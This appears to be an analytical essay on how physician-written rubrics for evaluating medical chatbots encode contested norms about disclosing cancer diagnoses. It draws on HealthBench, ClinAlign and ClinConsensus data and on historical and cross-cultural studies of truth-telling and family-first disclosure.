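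Missing information explained a little more of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked details that the user could have supplied, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. The son's message lacks details he could have supplied, so physicians might well disagree about answers to it. Asking him what his mother would want could settle some of those disagreements, but not whether her wishes should outweigh the family's.

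Borgohain and Mariathas also classified 70.3% of what the consensus criteria require as normative rather than factual or procedural. The category seems to cover evaluative wording in general, not just ethics, so a requirement to state an emergency referral clearly could count as normative even though doctors everywhere would accept it. The classification was decided by a vote among three language models, and it is uncertain because their individual figures ranged from 70.6% to 91.2% and their agreement was only moderate. Criteria with more normative wording produced more disagreement, but the wording, together with the length of the criterion and the answer, explained only about 1% of it.

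### Do the physicians share norms?

The 2.4% is weak evidence that physicians from many countries apply much the same norms, because it measures how lenient each physician is overall, and doctors with opposite norms can be equally lenient.

Suppose two doctors judge ten answers to the son on the criterion "handles the disclosure appropriately". Five answers advise telling the mother and five advise telling the relatives first. One doctor credits only the answers that advise telling the mother, and the other credits only those that advise telling the relatives first. They disagree about every answer, but because each credits five, the physician's share of the variance is zero and the whole dispute is counted under "everything else".

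Differences in norms are more likely to show up in how each physician treats each criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, the 15.8% of variation attributed to the criterion split in half, which suggests that about 8% of the variation comes from physicians applying particular criteria differently. That is over three times the share for general leniency. Some of this variation may reflect different norms, but it could also reflect different readings of vague wording.

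A more basic problem is that the physicians were asked only whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was right. Two physicians can therefore agree on every verdict while rejecting each other's norms. For example, Rubric A gives points for saying that the mother is entitled to know, and a doctor who thinks the family should decide would still confirm that Answer 1 says this.

The other possible explanation for the low figure is that the criteria never cover contested practices. None of HealthBench's seven themes is about breaking bad news or dealing with relatives, which supports this explanation, though a criterion on communication could touch on either. A consensus filter would also tend to remove criteria on contested practices if anyone proposed them. This explanation is therefore more plausible than shared norms, although the 2.4% alone is not evidence for one over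 the other.

Knowing each grader's country would help to test this, but the analysis has no such variable. Borgohain and Mariathas describe each judgment as having a criterion, a conversation, an answer, a verdict and an anonymized physician. They had to infer specialties from the cases each physician judged. If the data included countries, researchers could check whether doctors from Japan and the United States disagree with each other more than with colleagues at home. That test would still be limited, because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders and the judgments cover just 34 criteria. The data also exclude the tens of thousands of criteria for single conversations, where one doctor's norm could most easily enter.

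### Rubrics that a model drafts and physicians revise

HealthBench's physicians wrote their own criteria, whereas those in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised first drafts written by a language model. *ClinAlign* used 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer, and the majority decided. GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria in light of that choice. One physician revised the draft and a second checked it, and they repeated this until both accepted it. One round was enough for 75.3% of the questions, and none needed more than three.

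The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions. On the other 44.8%, about 3,150 questions, the majority overruled one of them. GPT-5.1 received only the winning choice, so the dissenting physician's reasons did not enter the draft. If two physicians preferred the answer that told the son to be open with his mother and one preferred the gradual approach, the draft would be based on the preference for openness. A later reviewer who shared the dissenter's view could object, but only after noticing what the finished list left out.

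The physicians also had little time to raise such objections. Their work took 632.2 hours in total, at $24 an hour. They spent an average of about five and a half minutes per question, which apparently covered three votes, a revision and a check. That may be enough to catch a wrong dose, but it leaves little time to discuss what a family owes a dying patient.

The revisions did improve the training. A small model trained on the revised rubrics scored 51.0 on HealthBench, against 46.9 for one trained on the unrevised drafts. On the safety and ethics part of LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, the model trained on the drafts did better, scoring 85.3 against 81.7. The paper gives no margins of error, so the second gap may be noise, but physicians' edits do not automatically raise scores on every ethics test.

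Lyu and colleagues then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 repeatedly summarized clusters of about 60 items into one, and physicians edited the results until they agreed. The researchers used the principles to generate rubrics for 16,872 more questions without any physician writing or checking them. On the original questions, a model trained with rubrics generated from the principles scored 51.1 on HealthBench, about as well as one trained with the physicians' own revisions. But a norm that appears in only one of 60 items is likely to disappear in the summary. The principles cover 21 types of task, including vaccination, insurance paperwork and return to sport, but none is specifically about breaking bad news or advising relatives.

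### A Chinese benchmark by Chinese physicians

If HealthBench avoids family-first disclosure because its physicians come from many places, a benchmark from one country might include it. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark from the technology company Alibaba. For this benchmark, 141 physicians in China built 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about 20% of those that passed an initial screening.

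The benchmark's 73 consensus criteria draw on expert interviews, existing evaluation methods and earlier research. Some are explicitly specific to China. Under one, models should prefer Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, and only later those written mainly for other populations. Others refer to China's laws on internet medicine, its drug regulator and its tiered hospital system.

But none of the 73 criteria deals with who should be told a diagnosis. Under one, the model should respect needs arising from "the user's religious, ethnic, or other cultural backgrounds", with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion as the example. The user in that example is the patient, but in the son's case the patient is his mother, and a grader could credit an answer for respecting his culture without considering what she wants. Another criterion covers questions about other people's health,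 but mainly in terms of privacy and guessing at diagnoses.

The consensus list may omit disclosure because Chinese physicians disagree among themselves, or because such questions are too rare for a list meant to cover all kinds of cases. The vague exception in China's disclosure law may also contribute. A mixture of cultures can't explain the omission. The benchmark's criteria for individual cases could still address disclosure. About 42% of its 75,000 criteria appear in only one case, so the consensus list shows only part of what its physicians reward.

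Physicians' checklists also differ from their practice. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored the answers. The answers met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Brevity probably explains some of this. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. But a checklist may also describe an ideal that the physicians who wrote it do not follow in the clinic.

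What doctors do about disclosing a diagnosis could differ greatly from the criteria they write. Doctors in Shandong often concealed cancer diagnoses, but a physician writing criteria for a company's public benchmark may hesitate to award points for concealment. Rubrics may therefore favor norms that doctors are comfortable putting in writing, even in countries where practice differs.

### What the projects disclose, and who is absent

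The three projects disclose different things about their experts.

| Rubrics | Experts | What is public about them | How the project handled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Specialties and the number of countries where they have practiced | Kept 34 shared criteria that physicians agreed on, alongside criteria for single conversations |
| ClinAlign, by Lyu and colleagues | 111 physicians | Specialties and seniority | Took a majority of three on the better answer, then required two physicians to accept the rubric |
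| ClinConsensus, by Zheng and colleagues | 141 physicians in China | Country, ranks and qualifications | Had a second physician review each case and senior clinicians audit a sample |

ClinAlign does not say where its physicians practice. This is a serious gap, because a hospital could not tell whose norms the rubrics reflect. The researchers work at Chinese institutions, but the questions came from users of international chat platforms. ClinConsensus is clearer, although doctors in China may differ by region and generation. In their Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues thank four physicians by name and three anonymously.

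The physicians' training, place of practice and views on the disputed questions matter more here than their names. A project could publish all three in aggregate without identifying anyone. Briefly surveying each physician on whether relatives may hear a diagnosis before the patient does would reveal more about the group's norms than counting the countries represented.

Physicians wrote or approved the criteria in all three projects, and nurses, patients and relatives had no comparable role. Nurses often spend more time with patients than doctors do, and the son's mother might well ask a nurse about her scan. Including nurses is feasible, since WHBench's panel has fertility nurses as well as surgeons and other doctors.

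ClinAlign began with data recording which chatbot answers the people asking the questions preferred, then replaced their choices with physicians'. Individual physicians matched the users' choices 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to systematic differences between clinicians and laypeople. But their figures also imply that two physicians agreed only about 70% of the time, so physicians differed from users only somewhat more than from one another.

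Physicians have good reason to overrule users on a dangerous drug combination, because a layperson may not recognize the danger. They do not have the same reason to decide whether a patient should hear that she is dying, because a medical degree gives them no special authority over what she or her family values. Chatbot users are not a substitute for seriously ill patients either. Patients would probably disagree among themselves, with some wanting every detail and others preferring to leave the news to a son or daughter.

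## Telling patients the truth about serious illness

In 1961, most American doctors would probably have gone along with the son. That year Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, and 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Even doctors who did tell often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy", according to *Communication*, a short history of the subject by Tomori, Angelos and Bennett. In 1977, researchers gave the same questionnaire to staff at a university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

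Both surveys measured what doctors preferred, which may differ from what they did, and the two hospitals may have attracted different kinds of doctors. Only 38% of the 699 people sent the second survey replied. But nonresponse can't explain the reversal, because even if everyone who didn't reply had preferred not to tell patients, about 37% of the staff would still have favored telling them, compared with roughly 10% in Oken's sample.

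### What changed in the United States

Withholding bad news was the older tradition. Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit (2023), in *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World*, trace it to Hippocrates, who told physicians to conceal most things from the patient. There were always dissenters. *What to Tell the Patient with Cancer*, an American article from the early 1960s, held that truthfulness is almost always better than deception in the long run. Keeping only the criteria that doctors agreed on at the time would have excluded this view, which became the norm within 20 years.

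Several things changed in the meantime. Treatment improved, so cancer was less often fatal. Informed consent became standard, and patients cannot consent to treatment for a disease they don't know they have. In 1972 the trustees of the American Hospital Association affirmed a Patient's Bill of Rights, which included the right to complete information about diagnosis and prognosis. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross interviewed dying patients and reported that their first distress normally gave way to acceptance, which weakened the fear that the truth would destroy them. *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of*, an encyclopedia article, adds that as hospitals grew, a doctor who wanted to deceive a patient had to involve dozens of other staff. It is hard to say how much each change contributed. The AMA's principle that physicians should deal honestly with patients dates from 1980, so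 that part of the written code followed the change in attitudes.

Patients' wishes probably changed much less. Tomori and colleagues describe a 1950 study in which 89% of 100 cancer patients and 82% of 100 people without known cancer said they would rather know. So for at least a decade before Oken's survey, American doctors seem to have followed a norm that most of their patients would have rejected.

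Doctors in both surveys gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy. Novack and colleagues concluded that physicians were still relying on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than on properly designed studies. Clinical experience is also the main qualification of the physicians who write rubrics. It is a good reason to trust a physician's criterion about chest pain, but on disclosure, doctors used it to justify opposite policies within a single generation.

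A rubric therefore records the norm of the time it was written. If three randomly chosen doctors from Oken's 1961 survey had voted on a criterion against telling patients the truth, there is a 73% chance that all three would have endorsed it. For three doctors from the 1977 survey, the chance of unanimously endorsing the opposite criterion would have been 91%. Neither panel would have had much disagreement, so the votes would have given no sign that the norm was recent or about to change. A model trained on the 1961 criterion would keep applying it until someone rewrote the criterion and retrained the model.

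### Italy, Spain, Japan, China and Iran

Italy's written rules changed almost as quickly. *Truth Telling to the Patient* (Lagay, 1999) reprinted a 1992 essay by Antonella Surbone, an Italian oncologist who had practiced in the United States. The medical code that Surbone studied in the late 1970s let doctors hide a lethal prognosis from the patient "but not from the family". The 1989 revision required doctors to inform patients and answer their questions clearly, but still let them soften or withhold a grave prognosis if they told the family. In a 1991 study of 1,171 Italian breast cancer patients, 47% said someone had told them they had cancer.

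Later reports from southern Europe describe similar practices. Sarafis and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which nearly 70% of patients with terminal cancer had not learned their diagnosis from their doctors. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* (Hira, Palnati and Bhakta, 2025), a review of 25 studies, found that doctors in Italy, Spain and Portugal tended to disclose only part of the truth, though communication was gradually becoming more open.

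In Japan, doctors began to tell more patients their diagnosis in the early 1990s, and national guidelines recommended direct disclosure in 1998. The change was slow. *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients*, a 2006 Japanese paper, cites a government study which found that only 46% of terminal cancer patients knew their diagnosis. Doctors also began disclosing the diagnosis sooner than the prognosis. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, a survey of the Japanese public from about the same time, notes that many doctors still concealed details of the prognosis, especially when the disease was incurable. The mother's doctors could therefore tell her that she has cancer, as the newer norm recommends, but still follow the older norm and not tell her how long she is likely to live.

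Practice also differs between East Asian countries, so there is no single "Asian norm", just as there is no single American one. In a study published in 2015, Morita and colleagues surveyed 505 palliative care doctors in Japan, 207 in Taiwan and 211 in South Korea. Hira and colleagues report that the odds of a doctor telling the patient before the family were 1.7 times as high in Japan, and 4.9 times as high in Taiwan, as in South Korea.

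One comparison between American and Japanese doctors concerns children, so it should not be used as evidence about adults like the mother. Parsons and colleagues (2007) surveyed 350 American and 362 Japanese pediatric oncologists and found that 65% of the Americans, but only 9.5% of the Japanese, always told young patients that they had cancer. Mayer, Parsons and colleagues (2005), in *School re‐entry after a cancer diagnosis*, asked samples of the same size about a child returning to school. More than 80% of the Americans, but only 26% of the Japanese, favored telling both the school and the child's classmates.

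Even this gap has narrowed. Iwahata, Takae and colleagues, in *Investigation of Fertility Preservation Education Videos for Pediatric Patients*, surveyed pediatric cancer specialists in Japan in 2019 and in the United States in 2020 and 2021. The share of Japanese doctors who always or usually told children had risen from 38% to 68% for those aged 7 to 9, and was now 95% for those aged 15 to 17. All the American doctors who answered the question always or usually told children of every age, but there were only 20 of them. In Japan, only 12% of the society's members returned usable questionnaires, and doctors interested in communication may have been more likely to respond.

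Papers can keep citing old figures after medical practice has changed. In 2013 Sarafis and colleagues still gave 13% as the share of Japanese doctors who talk openly with cancer patients about their diagnosis, 15 years after the guidelines recommended doing so. A language model that drafts "Japanese" criteria from text like this could reproduce a norm that Japanese doctors have been abandoning.

The largest survey in Iran, from 2014, covered 1,226 cancer patients. Most wanted to know their diagnosis or prognosis, but only 46.7% had received the diagnosis, according to *Attitudes toward Telling the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran*, a review of 21 studies (Karimi Rozveh, Nabi Amjad and colleagues, 2017). In China, Jiang and colleagues (2007) asked 382 cancer patients and 482 relatives whether a patient should know about an early-stage cancer, and then about a terminal one.

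| Place and date | What patients wanted | What doctors or relatives did or preferred | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950 and 1961 | 89% of cancer patients preferred to know | 90% of doctors preferred not to tell | Tomori and colleagues |
| Japan, 1991 | 69% wanted to know | 32% of families wanted the patient to know | Iwahata and colleagues |
| China, 2007, early-stage cancer | 91% wanted to know | 70% of relatives wanted the patient to know | Hira and colleagues |
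| China, 2007, terminal illness | 61% wanted to know | 34% of relatives wanted the patient to know | Hira and colleagues |
| Iran, 2012 | All 385 wanted to know the prognosis | 60% of the patients had not learned the diagnosis | Karimi Rozveh and colleagues |

### When local doctors and local patients disagree

In each of these places, more patients wanted to be told the truth than doctors or relatives were ready to tell. A rubric written by local physicians may therefore not suit local patients, since it could reproduce the norm of the people who have been withholding the information.

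Doctors can hold one norm for their patients and another for themselves. Of the 180 Shandong physicians Wang and colleagues surveyed, 82% would not tell a patient if the family asked them not to, but 81% would want to know if they had cancer themselves. If all of them answered both questions, at least 63% gave both answers. Nearly half would want to withhold the diagnosis from a member of their own family. These doctors may see patients as more fragile than themselves, or they may fear a dispute with the relatives. Either way, asking them "Should the doctor tell?" would produce very different rubric criteria from asking "Would you want to know?"

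*Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information*, a 2021 survey of 164 doctors in Amman, found that those who were not always truthful tended to regard non-disclosure as ethical and good for patients' health. Yet most of the doctors surveyed seemed to welcome a law that would enforce disclosure. Israel has had such a law since 1996, but *Truth-telling and doctor-assisted death as perceived by Israeli physicians*, published in 2019, found doctors there still about evenly divided on telling patients the full truth. In Israel, too, a rubric based on the law would therefore differ from one based on doctors' views.

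The patient surveys also have weaknesses. Researchers can't easily ask patients who don't know they have cancer whether they want to hear about it, so many surveys ask about hypothetical cases or recruit people who already know. Someone who says yes to a hypothetical question may feel differently about a real diagnosis. In the Chinese figures, the share of patients who want to know falls as the news gets worse. For a terminal illness like the mother's, about six in ten of those patients would want to be told and four in ten would not, so a rule of always telling or never telling would go against the wishes of many of them.

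### Arguments for telling and for withholding

The argument from autonomy is that a patient who doesn't know what is wrong with her cannot decide what to do about it. She may agree to an operation, refuse one, or spend her last good month in a hospital because of a false belief that other people chose for her.

A more practical reason to tell patients the truth is that it lets them plan. Surbone describes patients from the early 1980s whose families knew the truth when they did not. A businessman whose doctors told him he had gastritis died with his finances unresolved. A divorced mother of four suspected the truth about her "arthritis" and secretly tried, without success, to arrange for her children's future. Not knowing can also affect treatment. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* cites evidence that patients who were too optimistic about their prognosis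 often asked for treatments that most physicians would consider futile. The causation could partly run the other way, since people determined to fight a disease may also be inclined to think they will beat it.

Hiding a diagnosis can also damage trust, because patients often find out from the treatment, other people or the internet, and may then doubt everything else their doctor and relatives tell them. In Surbone's cases, all the patients knew or strongly suspected their diagnosis, but the pretense kept them from talking about it with anyone.

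*Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* distinguishes a duty not to lie from a duty to volunteer information. The argument from trust mainly supports the duty not to lie, while the arguments from autonomy and planning support both. The son wants help both to lie and to withhold information. A rubric could penalize the lie and still leave open how much her doctors should tell her if she doesn't ask.

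Those who favor withholding the truth fear that it will harm the patient. In a 1953 survey of Philadelphia doctors, one described a patient who seemed healthy until he learned that he had cancer, then lost interest in life and quickly declined. Such stories can't show what would have happened if the patient hadn't known. Families also fear that the doctor will take away the patient's hope. But a patient who knows she is dying can still hope to be free of pain or to see a grandchild married.

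Surbone explains that people in Italy often equated autonomy with isolation. A patient who receives frightening, complicated information and then has to decide alone may gain very little control over what happens to her. This is a serious objection to giving patients the facts and leaving them without support, but it doesn't justify deceiving them, since relatives can also support a patient who knows the truth. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004) similarly argue in *Breaking bad news* that Chinese views of autonomy and harm do not justify non-disclosure. They cite a Hong Kong population study in which most people wanted the information.

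Some patients prefer not to know. In his 1979 essay *On Telling Patients the Truth*, the American physician Lipkin describes a philosopher who had cancer and had watched his mother die of it. The philosopher asked for the truth about his illness but added that cancer was the one thing he wouldn't want to know about.

### Does knowing make patients worse off?

The strongest evidence for withholding a diagnosis comes from Tehran. In *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* (2009), Montazeri, Tavoli and colleagues interviewed 142 hospital patients with cancers of the digestive system, 52% of whom did not know that they had cancer. On scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the patients who didn't know scored higher than those who did for physical functioning (85 against 75), emotional functioning (69 against 60) and social functioning (88 against 76). Their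 overall quality of life was also slightly higher, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Among the patients who didn't know their diagnosis, 74% were illiterate and 46% had esophageal cancer, compared with 34% and 10% of those who knew. The differences in outcomes remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and the site of the cancer. But they did not adjust for how advanced the cancer was, and patients who feel worse may be more likely to guess what is wrong. The patients who knew also reported much more financial difficulty, 58 against 40 on a scale where higher is worse. Learning a diagnosis doesn't obviously cost money, so this gap suggests that the groups differed in some way the researchers didn't measure.

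How the patients found out may also matter. Montazeri and colleagues note that most Iranian patients who know their diagnosis learned it indirectly. The study may therefore have measured the effect of overhearing the news or working it out alone, which tends to happen when a diagnosis is kept secret. If so, it is poor evidence about what happens when a doctor tells a patient directly.

Other results are mixed. In a study of 129 Iranian lung cancer patients cited by Karimi Rozveh and colleagues, quality of life did not differ significantly between those who knew their diagnosis and those who didn't. Another study they cite found no link between awareness and anxiety or depression. A third found more anxiety among patients who knew, but it appears to have used the same 142 patients as the Tehran study, so it should not count as separate support. In a Chinese hospice study reviewed by Hira and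 colleagues, elderly patients who knew their diagnosis had a more positive attitude toward death, and relatives of those who didn't know were more likely to feel a psychological burden. Openness could explain these differences, but families may also be more willing to tell a parent who seems able to cope.

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to hear the news, and it is hard to see how an ethical study could. The evidence is too weak to support a criterion that treats it as medical fact that the truth will crush the mother, or that she will be better off hearing it. An answer that told the son "research shows patients do better when they know" would overstate the findings, even if its advice were good.

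### The therapeutic exception

The therapeutic exception, or therapeutic privilege, turns the argument from harm into a rule that lets doctors withhold information. Its scope depends on how serious the expected harm must be. The World Medical Association's declaration requires serious danger to the patient's life or health. Italy's 1989 code mentioned only the patient's "reactions", so a doctor could have applied the exception to anyone the news would make very sad, which includes almost everyone with a fatal disease.

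The exception also requires doctors to make a difficult prediction about how a patient will react to news she hasn't heard, usually without asking her. They often rely on relatives, but *What to Tell the Patient with Cancer* warned that relatives almost always underestimate how well a patient can cope. A chatbot is in a worse position because it has only the son's account and can't meet his mother. He hasn't said that she has ever been suicidal or that the shock might kill her, so the strict version would not cover his request. The loose version might, and if a criterion said only "recognizes that disclosure may sometimes be harmful," the grader wouldn't know which version its author meant.

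### Harm from the words themselves

For *Western Bioethics on the Navajo Reservation* (1995), Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo people, including patients, traditional healers and health workers, about discussing negative information in medical care. Many explained that thought and language can shape what happens, so a doctor who describes a possible bad outcome may help to bring it about. In their view, doctors and patients should therefore think and speak positively, which fits *hózhó*, a central Navajo idea that combines harmony, beauty and goodness. The usual argument from harm is instead that bad news hurts because of how the patient reacts to it.

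The belief conflicted with federal law. Since 1991, hospitals in the Medicare program have had to give every patient they admit information about advance directives, which record what treatment a person would want if she could no longer decide. The law was meant to protect patients' autonomy, but 86% of the people Carrese and Rhodes asked about such planning considered it a dangerous violation of traditional Navajo values.

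The interviews show what these people believed, not whether speaking of death brings it closer, and 34 people can't represent all Navajo patients. The study is still a problem for a criterion that favors disclosure to every patient. A gentler tone would not help someone who thinks the words themselves are dangerous. Patients themselves can object, not just relatives speaking for them, so a doctor who respects autonomy has a reason to keep quiet. A rubric that gave points for "discusses what to do if treatment fails" would reward an answer that such a patient might hear as a threat.

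### Offering the truth

*Offering Truth* (1993), by the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman, deals with families who ask doctors to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient. It suggests that the doctor offer the patient the chance to learn as much as she wants, rather than announce the diagnosis or hide it. The doctor might first ask what she understands about her illness, then whether she would like to know more or would rather leave such matters to someone else. If she asks what the scan showed, the doctor tells her. If she says "Talk to my son", the doctor has her permission to do so, and she has made a choice without having to hear the word "cancer". The doctor can ask again later, since people change their minds.

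This differs from waiting for the patient to ask. Tomori and colleagues describe the case of Miklos Arato, an American with pancreatic cancer whose doctors did not give him the survival statistics. He hadn't asked how long he could expect to live, so they assumed he didn't want to discuss it. After his death his family sued, and the California Supreme Court sided with the doctors. The court may have been right about the law, but a patient's silence doesn't reliably show what he wants. Arato might have been avoiding the subject, or he might not have known there was anything to ask.

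The patient may guess the news from the doctor's question. Wang and colleagues propose that, before anyone knows whether the results are good or bad, the doctor, patient and family agree who will hear them. If doctors ask every patient this at the start, patients can't infer anything from being asked. It is too late to do this in the mother's case, which is a reason for hospitals to make the question routine.

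Freedman's approach isn't neutral either, because it leaves the decision with the patient. A family that sees the decision as its own duty will feel that the doctor has taken it away. For someone who shares the beliefs that Carrese and Rhodes described, even an offer to discuss a bad outcome may be harmful. A doctor also can't always accept a patient's refusal to be told, for example when the patient has HIV and could infect a partner. But the approach has support in places where doctors often withhold the truth, as Wang and colleagues' proposal shows. Unlike a fixed rule about telling, it suits both the Chinese patients who would want to know about a terminal illness and those who wouldn't.

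For the son's request, a criterion based on Freedman's proposal would reward advising him to let his mother's doctors ask her what she wants to know, and would give no points for predicting her answer. The grader would need to check that the response recommends asking. Fan and Yoon's experiments suggest that graders might also credit a response that only says patients differ in how much they want to know.

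## Telling the family first and letting relatives decide

Freedman's approach lets the patient decide whether her relatives handle the news. Many families and doctors start with the relatives instead. Suppose a physician tries to recognize this with the criterion "Involves the family appropriately." Four different answers to the son could earn the points. One suggests he go with his mother to her next appointment so they hear the news together. Another says her doctors may brief him first so he is ready to support her. Another helps him persuade the doctors to tell her nothing. The last helps him choose between chemotherapy and hospice care on her behalf.

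The criterion doesn't distinguish between telling relatives as well as the patient, telling them first, letting them veto disclosure, and letting them choose the treatment. A doctor can accept one of these practices and reject the next. The son wants to veto disclosure. Rubric B's main criterion, that relatives should hear before the patient, doesn't address this, because the hospital has already told him first.

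### Who should know and who should decide

The best-known survey on these questions is *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995). Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or older at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a person with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient, whether the doctor should tell the family, and who should mainly decide about life-prolonging machines.

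| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that death is likely | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should mainly decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, but the groups disagreed about whether the patient should also be told. Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support.

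In every group, some people would tell the patient about the cancer but leave the decision about life support mainly to someone else. The share who would tell the patient was at least 19 percentage points higher than the share who would let the patient decide. The two views may also change separately. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favor telling the patient the diagnosis (83% compared with 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide.

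Ethnicity predicted people's answers better than income, education or religion did, but it predicted individual views poorly. A chatbot that assumed every Korean American in the survey opposed telling the patient the diagnosis would have been wrong about 47% of them. Answers also varied with age, as 25% of Korean Americans over 80 favored disclosure, compared with 52% of younger ones.

The survey is three decades old and covers one county. Respondents were asked what a doctor should do for "a person", and they may want something different for themselves, as the doctors in Shandong did. They could answer only yes or no about telling the patient, with no option for the doctor to ask the patient first. The question about the family did not mention who should hear first or whether the patient had agreed, so the 90% figure is evidence only that people thought relatives should be told as well.

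### Leukemia in four countries

*Disclosure and Truth in Physician–Patient Communication* (Rao and Torres, 2007) studied the order of disclosure more directly by asking 109 doctors in Argentina, Brazil, India and the United States how they would tell a patient about leukemia. The American doctors tended to tell the patient directly and explicitly. Doctors in the other three countries more often gave the news in small doses, told a relative first, or did both. The study averaged only about 27 doctors per country, so it can show a tendency but not reliable national rates.

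In *Doctor–patient communication has a cultural dimension*, a newspaper-style account of the research, Rao (2010) quotes an Indian doctor who adjusts the news to the patient's apparent strength. The doctor would tell some patients that they needed more tests and a stronger patient that cancer was one of several possibilities. With a weaker patient, the doctor would take aside whichever relative had come along. The doctor explains this by saying that Indians are family-oriented, but the doctor judges the patient's strength, and the patient has no say in that judgment or in which relative hears the news. This is closer to therapeutic privilege than to family authority, and a rubric that rewards "telling the family first" would not distinguish the two.

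Rao also describes waiting 12 weeks in the United States for a possible cancer diagnosis, and not telling family in India for the first four weeks, to protect them. Patients can have reasons for keeping news from relatives, and a doctor who automatically tells the family takes that choice away.

Relias Media's *Oncologists’ Attitudes Toward and Practices in Giving Bad News* describes a survey of 167 oncologists that came closer to measuring the family's veto. Doctors from Western countries were less likely than others to withhold bad news from a patient at the family's request. Only 13% of the sample, about 22 doctors, practiced in Asia, so the survey is weak evidence about any one Asian country.

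### Family-determination as a principle of its own

People who defend patient autonomy often see a family veto as a failure to respect it. In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, the philosopher Ruiping Fan (1997) argues that this criticism judges the East Asian principle of autonomy by the standards of the Western one. Fan denies that the two principles share any abstract content, whereas many bioethicists hold that autonomy has the same abstract content everywhere and that cultures differ only in how they apply it.

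The argument rests on three differences between the Western and East Asian principles. The individual decides under the Western principle, while the family decides under the East Asian one. In the Western view, what is good for a person is subjective, so the patient is the natural authority on it. In the East Asian view it is objective, so relatives can also judge it and the patient can be mistaken. Finally, the Western principle upholds independence rather than the harmonious dependence upheld by the East Asian one. If Fan is right, a criterion such as "respects autonomy" has two readings that conflict in the son's case, and the grader would have to pick one.

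The contrast is sharpest when a patient and the relatives disagree. In *East Asian Family and Biomedical Ethics*, the Japanese physician Hattori quotes Fan's example of a patient who refuses treatment because life no longer seems worth living. If the relatives judge otherwise, even a competent patient's wish does not prevail. In later work quoted in *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, Fan adds that the good of the family is more than the good of its individual members, which would explain why one member's refusal isn't decisive.

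Hattori finds Fan's account familiar and appealing but doubts that families can bear this much authority. Japanese households have become smaller, and many relatives who care for a sick or elderly person are exhausted. Hattori compares Fan with the American philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that a seriously ill person may have a duty to die when their care burdens the family too heavily. Fan and Hardwig both put the family as a whole before the individual, though Fan would probably reply that the family has a duty to care for the patient. Even so, a patient who constantly hears about family love may conclude that the loving thing to do is to stop being a burden.

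The Taiwanese essay *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy") argues that Fan's contrast between family-determination and self-determination may reinforce the idea that either the patient or the family must decide, when many decisions involve both. Its author, who reviews living organ donations for a hospital ethics committee, also worries that the theory could give too much power to the heads of families. Such committees check whether anyone has pressured the donor, which would make little sense if the family's agreement were enough.

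Fan's argument shows that a family veto can express a considered moral view, so a physician who rewards it isn't necessarily ignorant of autonomy. The argument gives weaker support to the son's request. Under the principle as Hattori presents it, each person should decide in harmony with the rest of the family, and his mother can't do that if she doesn't know there is a decision to make. The son also hasn't said whether his father or any siblings agree with him, so his request alone isn't yet a decision by the family.

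### When the patient hands over the decision

Someone who rejects Fan's argument can still accept much of what families do, because a patient may delegate decisions to her relatives. If the mother tells her doctors to talk to her son, he gets his authority from her, and following his advice respects her choice. Like Freedman, Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking the patient. They add that forcing a patient to make her own decisions when doing so goes against her deepest values may be another version of "doctor knows best".

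Some people want to delegate. In *Cultural perspectives of older nursing home residents*, a small interview study in eastern Taiwan, most participants refused to sign their own resuscitation orders because they felt incapable of making the decision and wanted someone else to make it. A few asked the researcher to decide for them. This supports delegation, but these residents knew what decision they were handing over, and the study doesn't show that a relative is always the right person to make it.

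The son's mother doesn't know, and nobody has asked her. To delegate the decision, she would need to know that there was something serious to decide and be able to change her mind later. Treating her silence as consent would mean predicting what she would say, usually from her age and background. The Los Angeles figures show how often such a prediction could be wrong.

Even an answer from the patient can be hard to interpret. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* describes a case based on a real one at an Oregon hospital. A Russian-speaking patient's daughter begged the doctor not to say too much to her father. The doctor asked everyone to leave so he could speak to the patient alone. Father and daughter conferred in Russian, and the father said, "Doctor, we want to do what is best." He may have been leaving the decision to her, or she may have told him what to say. A private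 conversation through a professional interpreter would be better evidence of what he wanted.

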